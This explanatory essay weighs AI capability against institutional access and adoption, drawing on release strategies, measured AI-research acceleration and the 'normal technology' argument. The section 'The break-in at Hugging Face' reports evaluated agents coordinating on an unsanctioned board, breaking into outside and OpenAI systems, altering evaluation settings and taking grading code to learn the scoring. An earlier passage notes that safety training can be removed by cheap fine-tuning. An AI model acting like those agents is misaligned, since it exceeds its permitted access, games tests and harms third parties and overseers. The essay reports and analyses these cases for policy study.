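# Access to Advanced AI and Its Integration into Institutions: How Far They Shape Outcomes, and How They Are Governed

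## The question and its terms

Advanced AI models write software, analyse documents, carry out research and work through long tasks with little supervision. Their effect on a society depends on what they can do, who may use them, and how companies, government departments and armed forces use them. Researchers and policymakers disagree about how much each of these matters, and so about how different the futures of two societies with the same AI model could be. Those who expect little difference think the laboratories will settle most of what matters, while those who expect a large one care more about permissions, purchasing, staffing and law, which are mostly controlled by people who don't train models.

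Few people think that either access to advanced AI or its integration into institutions determines outcomes alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts guided, concludes that the social impact of a given level of capability also depends on deployment, use and response. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) goes further. It compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and gives institutional frameworks more weight than technological capability. Checking that claim requires defining its terms and what it would mean for one factor to outweigh another.

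### What counts as transformative

An early and widely used definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends on effects, so a system could meet it without consciousness and without many human abilities. Because this leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a longer version that can be met in any one of three ways. AI could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or those that accounted for more than half of world wages, at about the cost of hiring people. Finally, an AI-centred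 technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself be the main driver of such a transition.

Under the short definition of transformative AI, no AI is transformative until society has changed, so capability alone could never be enough. Most of the long definition describes what systems are able to do, whether or not anyone lets them do it. Two people could therefore disagree about whether capability decides the outcome only because they are using different definitions. The question stays open if we define transformative AI as AI whose effects on society *would* be comparable to those of the industrial revolution, and don't specify what else has to be in place.

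In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) noticed that writers used "transformative" for changes of very different sizes, so they split the term into three levels. Narrowly transformative AI irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important parts of life, as electricity did. Only radically transformative AI, the top level, brings change on the scale of the industrial revolution. They thought wider use of the AI available in 2019 could be enough to cause narrowly transformative change, and gave surveillance as an example. They wrote that whether surveillance permanently strengthens authoritarian governments against dissent depends more on politics than on technology.

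### One case for the other terms

A model's **capability** is what it can do when someone uses it competently. For a model that finds security flaws in source code, this means how many serious flaws it finds, in what kinds of program, and with how many false alarms. Capability does not depend on who has access to the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose capability is at or near the highest that exists at the time.

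**Access** means having both permission and the practical means to use, study or modify the model, on stated terms. A hospital has access if its security team is allowed to send its code to the model and can afford to. A licence gives a hospital permission, but little practical ability to use the model if nobody there can understand the results.

**Deployment** is putting the system into use. The developer, the organisation that built the model, deploys it by giving customers access to it. When the developer's own engineers run the model on company code, that is internal deployment, which often starts before anyone outside has the model. A hospital that uses the model in its own work is also a deployer.

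**Integration** goes further. Suppose the hospital rewrites its procedures so that no software update reaches the wards until the model has scanned it, and lets go of the contractors who used to do the checking. Now the work stops if the model disappears. (Engineers often use "integration" for something narrower, the joining of a model to other software such as a content filter or a chat window; that is the sense in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.)

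**Diffusion** is the spread of such use through an economy or society, for example to other hospitals, then to banks and water companies. A model can be extremely capable and available to everyone but still barely diffused. A flaw-finding model that diffused completely might well transform computer security, but it would probably still not be transformative in the full sense.

### The parts of access

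Whether a model is "open" or "closed" is too coarse a question. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, break access into three parts:

- the **aspect** of the model that someone can reach, such as its outputs, its code, its training data or its weights, the numbers it learned in training and which fix how it behaves;
- the **style** of access, which runs from querying the model, through inspecting its workings and fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples), to holding the weights and altering them at will;
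- the **group** that has it, for instance the developer's own staff, a government institute, outside auditors, academic researchers or the public.

A developer can change one part of an access arrangement without changing the others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, so that they could scan their own code. On 2 June it extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026) but kept the same model. Different groups also want access for different purposes. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between governments that want to assess a model before release, independent evaluators who test its safety, and defenders who want to fix their own systems. Access that suits a defender,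 such as plain querying, may be useless to an evaluator.

Access also takes more than permission. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes some part of a system available, from access, which requires computing resources, usable tools and a system that suits the task and the user's language. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but most of the people allowed to use it could not afford to run it on their own hardware, which by the paper's early-2025 estimate required at least $200,000 of graphics chips, before the cost of servers.

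The form of access also affects what a model can do, which makes access and capability hard to separate. For an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) defines the relevant capability as whatever a well-resourced actor can extract through fine-tuning, which may be much more than the released version will do. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. So a model that refuses to write attack code for a customer may write it for someone who has the weights. Toh and Jain still separate the decision about how capable a system may become from the decision about who may obtain a given capability. That seems right, although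 the second decision can change how capable the system is in practice.

### From internal use to open weights

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options in a range of six levels.

| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Example, at its first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; they may not know the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
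| Gradual or staged | Use smaller or earlier versions while the developer holds back the rest | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests into a website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Connect their own programs to the model, and sometimes fine-tune it | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights on their own machines | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of that, and study the training data and code as well | BigScience's BLOOM |

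The range is convenient but slightly untidy, because staged release is more a timetable than a degree of openness. A developer can also restrict any level short of fully open to people it has vetted, as trusted-access programmes do. Kembery and colleagues add that a single spectrum can mislead, because the uses people get from a model don't necessarily grow in step with its openness.

A developer can easily move a model toward the open end of the range, but not back. A developer that hosts a model can monitor and limit its use, cut users off and update the safeguards. Once someone has copied the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy. Sometimes the move is accidental. In 2022 Stability AI began hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman they leaked after 12 days. Too little access is also a problem, because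 it leaves the company that controls the model with more power and can delay outside safety research.

Developers were already experimenting with ways to limit access in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied misuse, bias and detection, and some partners worked with the larger models under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

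It is unclear whether the nine-month delay helped. OpenAI saw people discussing misuse online but found little sign of actual misuse, which is equally consistent with a successful precaution and with a model that was never very dangerous. Meanwhile, students at two universities independently replicated GPT-2. One decided against publishing, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. By the last stage of the release, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that secrecy was no longer workable because motivated people could reproduce the results anyway.

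GPT-2's staged release ended with the weights in public. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) named an arrangement that need not end in public release. The developer keeps the model and controls how people use it, to allow safe uses and prevent dangerous ones. This requires the developer to restrict what users can do with the system and to stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. A hosted model with a good filter would meet the first requirement but fail the second if its weights were also free to download.

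### When one factor matters more than another

Claims that capability matters more than institutions, or the reverse, need to be tested for a particular outcome and date. The first step is to hold institutions fixed, vary capability over the range it could realistically have by that date, and note how far the outcome moves. The second is to hold capability fixed and vary institutions over their own realistic range. Whichever moves the outcome further is the greater determinant of that outcome at that date. Comparing two societies that have the same model covers only the second step, and comparing one society under two different models covers only the first. People who argue from only one of these comparisons tend to find what they were looking for.

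How much AI capability and its use by organisations each shape outcomes depends largely on how much each varies over the period considered. Over a few weeks, capability seldom changes much, while organisations may already differ a great deal in how well they use it. Over years, the range of possible capability widens. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treated everything from a plateau to dramatic acceleration as plausible for 2030. Institutions can also change a lot in that time.

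In a hypothetical example, a new model reveals 1,000 flaws in the software a society runs on, and defenders get the model eight weeks before the public, which includes attackers. This head start is one form of what writers on AI policy call an adaptation buffer. If defenders start with N flaws and patch a fixed share r of the remaining flaws each week, N × (1 − r)^w flaws are still open when the model is released to the public after w weeks. A society that patches 10% a week has about 430 flaws left after eight weeks, and one that patches 2% has about 851. Both figures double if the model finds twice as many flaws.

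| Head start | 1,000 flaws, 10% a week | 1,000 flaws, 2% a week | 2,000 flaws, 10% a week | 2,000 flaws, 2% a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 900 | 980 | 1,800 | 1,960 |
| 8 weeks | 430 | 851 | 861 | 1,702 |
| 26 weeks | 65 | 591 | 129 | 1,183 |

Doubling the model's productivity raises the number of flaws still open after eight weeks from 430 to 861. Cutting the patching rate from 10% to 2% has nearly the same effect, raising it to 851. The model's productivity matters far more after one week, because there has been little time to patch, but the patching rate matters far more after 26 weeks.

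The example also shows that the value of the access rule depends on what institutions can do with the time, or more broadly on their resilience, the ability to withstand, contain and recover from harm. In the same eight weeks, the faster society closes about 570 flaws and the slower one about 149, though both go without public use of the model for just as long. The slower society would need about 42 weeks to get down to 430 open flaws.

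Real patching looks closer to the slow case, though the figures do not give a weekly rate. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that progress was now limited by the work of verifying, disclosing and patching them. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. Some of those disclosures were presumably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without Anthropic's knowledge.

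The invented model also treats capability and patching as independent, an oversimplification that bears on the whole dispute. An AI model would raise the patching rate if it wrote good fixes and lower it if it found more flaws than maintainers could read. For example, if the faster society could still close only 570 flaws in eight weeks, an AI model that found 2,000 would leave 1,430 open, rather than the 861 expected at an unchanged patching rate.

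Much of the disagreement about advanced AI comes from different guesses about these ranges, dates and interactions. One view is that capability matters most, and that sufficiently powerful AI will remake any society that has it, so differences in access and organisation will matter little by comparison. Another is that adoption matters most, because the effects arrive only as fast as organisations rebuild their work around AI, which most of them do slowly. A third is that outcomes depend mainly on who directs the AI that governments and companies have come to depend on, and whether anyone else can check or stop them.

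## The view that capability decides the outcome

Those who think capability matters most expect its effects to be very large. Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025) predict in their scenario *AI 2027* that "the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will be enormous", greater than that of the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. They want governments to ban the construction of such systems, but on their view no licence or workplace rule would help once one existed.

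The case rests on four claims, and someone could accept some and reject others. First, a developer can put a new model to its most consequential use, AI research, before the model has any customers. Second, if research then goes faster, the developer may pull far ahead before society reacts. Third, competition forces other organisations to adopt whatever works. Fourth, a system that escapes its operators' control can do harm regardless of who was licensed to use it.

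### The developer's own use

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research. Early in the story, the models make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. By March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coding agent, but progress is only about four times as fast because coding is no longer the bottleneck. So the scenario allows for friction, but only inside one company, and no other organisation has to reorganise.

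Something like the start of this happened at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that before June its coding agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August the agents logged 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human one. By October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median researcher's usage was worth more than $600 a day at list prices in August and $2,400 in October. That fits the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Running time measures only activity, so an agent that runs all night without making progress still adds to it.

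None of this required a customer, and it took only months. Mink points out in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that a lab with early access to a model has time to work out how to use it, and that a large computing budget then lets it do so at scale. Similarly, The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings.

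AI research is unusually easy to hand over to AI, though. The work is already on computers, many experiments give quick results, and no patient or planning authority has to agree to them. A drug that a model designs overnight still needs a clinical trial. Even inside OpenAI, people set the priorities and decide what to scale up, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. The developer's own use of its models therefore matters most if faster AI research matters most, which depends on how much faster the research gets.

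### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

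The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Its growth rate depends a good deal on how one fits the trend lines. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the LessWrong forum, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic built its larger Mythos models, followed by a smaller acceleration.

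| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main reading of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay, one jump and then a steeper line | 1.63 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

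METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An ordinary increase in spending is a less likely explanation for what METR saw at Anthropic. Leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue means more money for compute. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the Anthropic result.

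Readers can't check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public benchmark curve is decent evidence that something sped up, but the public mostly has to rely on METR's word that AI was the cause. METR's word deserves some weight, since it took no payment and had seen the data.

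The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by that much. The private version was worded less confidently, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated from that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

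Doubling the overall pace would take much more than doubling researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) defines a model's effective compute as its training compute, C, multiplied by M, the factor by which better algorithms increase what that compute can achieve. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates, so the overall rate is g(M) + g(C). If g(C) stays the same and the total doubles, g(M) has to rise by a factor of 2 + g(C)/g(M), which is 3 if algorithms and compute had contributed equally before. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

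Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so increasing it by a factor of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The agreement between the figures of 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because one comes from a very simple model and the other from people's impressions of their own work.

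Other attempts to measure the uplift have a similar problem. Kwa, a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report of an eightfold rise in merged code, and the discussion focused on the work researchers do besides coding. If that work took half their time and nothing could replace it, even instantaneous coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise would then mean either that other work limits output less than this assumes, or that much of the extra code has little value.

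OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Researchers also changed what they delegated, so some of the gain may come from better choices of task. The results were very uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 75% failure rate on complex code for running models. Researchers still complained of poor judgement and "AI slop". In interviews, they credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

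Google DeepMind's evidence conflicts with Anthropic's. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported in October that the lab had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The situation may have changed within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant something looser than a measurable speed-up. The October figures deserve more weight than a remark in an interview, and they make it hard to generalise from Anthropic to the whole industry.

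### Whether the leader pulls away

Whether faster research widens a developer's lead depends on when its rivals speed up too. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of a rival when its pace doubles. If the rival gets the same boost only once its own models reach the same level, it stays three months behind, but the gap in capability doubles because each month now brings twice as much progress. If the rival never gets the boost, the gap in capability grows every month by a month of progress at the old pace. If both speed up on the same day, the gap in capability stays the same, and the rival is six weeks behind instead of three months.

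Much therefore depends on whether the strongest models help their developer well before rivals have anything similar, though this may matter less than it seems because rivals have other ways to keep up. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

The more dramatic forecasts depend on the speed-up compounding, with each better model accelerating work on the next. Cotra writes that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year. The best reason for doubt is Cotra's own assumption that algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour when experiment compute is fixed, so four times the labour only doubles progress. Ideas also keep getting harder to find. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks. METR saw no obvious barrier to further acceleration over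 the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

The idea that society will react late has better support. METR measured an acceleration that began around October 2025, but its estimate became public in November 2026. Mowshowitz observes that if people had seen only the public models, they could have believed there was a single jump and the trend was otherwise unchanged; the scores of unreleased models ruled that out. Well-informed outsiders also missed the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows these questions closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

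### Competition and adoption

Most of AI's effects outside the laboratory still depend on people other than its developers using it. Those who think capability decides the outcome answer that competition will push them to adopt it. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that institutions will adopt AI over decades. In a reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argued that professionals such as doctors and lawyers had taken up chatbots much faster than that, even where mistakes can do serious harm.

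AI researchers act as if they need advanced AI. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would make a hypothetical trade of 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Developers also face competitive pressure. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that on 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The company had released a new model three days earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

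But competition forces quick change only where customers can leave and slow organisations fail. A court or a tax office can lag for many years without losing its work to a rival. Companies also compete on reliability, so a bank may benefit from waiting for a better agent. AI labs are a poor guide to what other employers will do, because an AI researcher can discard a bad experiment. And if AI's effects have to pass through other organisations, the speed at which those organisations change determines when the effects arrive, which partly supports the opposing view.

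### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI system that gets out of control can affect outcomes even if no institution has adopted it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

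OpenAI's own systems were also a target. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes the company's account that on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The next day OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. California sued the company in November.

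The agents were running in the developer's own evaluation, with no public release, so a rule about which customers may use a model would not have applied to them. This is the strongest evidence for the claim that a system can cause harm regardless of who is licensed to use it, and the systems involved were far from superintelligent.

Yet much depended on what OpenAI let the agents access and how closely it watched them. The company tightened both afterwards, which would have been pointless if only capability mattered. Better isolation might have prevented the break-in. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superintelligence would get around any such barrier, and that a containment failure against weaker systems is hardly reassuring. Still, people noticed this failure, shut things down and rebuilt the environment. The disagreement is about whether containment can improve as fast as the systems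 it has to contain, and one incident isn't enough to settle that. The fact that these agents broke rules to learn about a test also doesn't show that later ones will try to seize power.

### Slowing or capping capability

If capability decides the outcome, the natural policy is to slow its growth or limit how far it goes. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had already raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as systems approach recursive self-improvement. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further, proposing that laboratories agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

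Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure for a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that actually comes next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is precise, easy to compute, and does not depend on anyone's choice of exam questions.

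Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection seems serious because reinforcement learning can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory could stay under a perplexity cap while its models became more dangerous.

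Restrictions on a single model have a similar weakness, as OpenAI found in August when it slowed work on its Astra model but hardly slowed its research as a whole. On 7 August the company confined Astra to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that decline, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%.

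Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Smaller-scale research continues. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the time would go into security and alignment, the work of making models pursue what people intend. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. On that estimate, the delay achieves little if the only aim is to slow capability, but it may do more good if Anthropic's security really improves.

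As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. This is a rule about access, because it limits what the company's own staff may do with the model without changing the model's capability. It applies to the step that makes internal use so important on this view. The wait is short, though, and researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Outsiders would also need something like METR's access to Anthropic's internal data to know whether the company had kept to the rule.

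## The view that adoption by institutions decides the outcome

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument that laboratories do not set the pace of change. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, because its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, since it also covers electricity and the internet. They mean that AI will probably follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, those with uses in almost every industry, unless specific evidence shows otherwise.

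Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and the argument does not depend on models being weak. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, they warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that anyone who had adopted their view because of that disappointment had probably misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough in capabilities would not be evidence against their view.

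### Four stages

The essay divides the path from a new method to a changed society into four stages. The table combines the essay's definitions with the measures and limits in Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Benchmarks | Herding around popular ideas, computing costs |
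| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products, such as an AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps professionals | Unreliability, the need to learn from real use |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and firms, laws and norms change to suit it | Economic indicators | Reorganisation, legislation, custom |

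Each limit has its own cause, so removing one leaves the others in place. If a laboratory invents twice as fast, accountants must still learn new ways of working and legislatures must still amend statutes. The stages also affect each other, because developers improve a product by watching it fail in use. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, but this took more than two decades because their mistakes could kill people. In Cotra and Narayanan's debate, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra distinguishes two delays in this process: developers must wait for data, and people may not want to be test subjects.

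Narayanan drew on this in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. He argued that existing models are already good enough to transform the economy, and that even if the models never improved, organisations would gradually clear the remaining barriers over a couple of decades.

On this view, the same chain of stages explains why benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment. Whoever deploys a model decides what it may access, who checks its work and what happens when it fails. The model often lacks the information to tell a harmful use from a harmless one. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketing department or a fraudster, and whether the email does harm depends on how the sender uses it.

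The July break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for this claim because it happened during a developer's test. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer with the security principle of least privilege, recommended in their essay, which gives a user or program only the access its task requires. But part of the risk would then lie in the laboratory, where a hospital's or bank's caution makes no difference.

### Factories and hospitals

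Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical evidence is the electrification of factories, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos were common but the gains did not show up in productivity statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that factory owners' stubbornness alone does not explain the delay, because electrification by itself brought no substantial gains in efficiency. An electric motor that drives the same machines in the same building does much the same job as a steam engine. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line. This also required new forms of process control, different hiring and training, and more autonomy for workers, which firms could work out only by experiment.

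This is good evidence that long delays can occur even when the technology is available and people are willing to use it, but much weaker evidence about how long the delay will be for AI. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory, while a law firm might only have to change its software and job descriptions. The authors accept that new AI features now reach users instantly, but think this has sped up diffusion only slightly.

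For high-stakes uses, supporters of this view cite an example from hospitals. Epic, a hospital software supplier, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

The validation was misleading because one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. In historical records, that prescription often meant a doctor had recognised the illness, so the tool could score well by detecting the doctor's diagnosis. A useful warning has to come before the prescription, when the tool lacks one of its best predictors. More of the same historical data would not have exposed the error, because it would also have included prescriptions that followed a doctor's diagnosis.

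The Epic case supports the claim that test results can be a poor guide to performance at work, but it fits less well with the claim that safety concerns slow adoption. One of the essay's references describes the tool as widely implemented. Hospitals had installed it before independent researchers published their check, so institutions can evidently adopt AI early and badly.

The essay also gives broader evidence that adoption is slow. Its authors and colleagues had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. The essay gives safety as a major reason, since simple models are easier to understand and check. Another possibility is that complicated models predict people's lives little better than simple ones, in which case the organisations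 lost almost nothing by waiting.

### Reliability and unwritten knowledge

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably. An agent that scores 70% on a benchmark might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, in which case an employer could give it those tasks and leave the rest to people. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, so that someone has to check all its work. According to Narayanan, none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

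The team therefore grouped 10 to 12 measures of reliability under four headings: consistency, robustness to small changes in the environment, calibration (whether an agent can tell if it has succeeded) and operational safety (whether its failures are recoverable). They tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy improved greatly, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

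Small error rates matter a lot in long tasks. If a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish without an error in only 36% of attempts. To reach 90%, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better, so progress in calibration could close the gap faster than this arithmetic suggests. Newer models may already have narrowed the gap, judging by the recent gains of OpenAI's research agents.

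Organisations also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. An experienced claims handler may know which exceptions the company tolerates and which colleague has to approve them, and none of this appears in the manual a model could read. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will have to learn by doing, separately in each sector and, for complex work, perhaps in each organisation. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy make it harder to share the lessons, so the tenth hospital to install a system may repeat much of the work of the first.

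### Capability and power

The later parts of the essay apply this reasoning to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that power, rather than intelligence, determines how AI affects the world. The fear is that greater capability will give AI systems more power, and that more power will lead to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think the first step is unavoidable, so they try to make powerful systems share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block that step with limited permissions, audits, monitoring and automatic shutoffs. They do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor.

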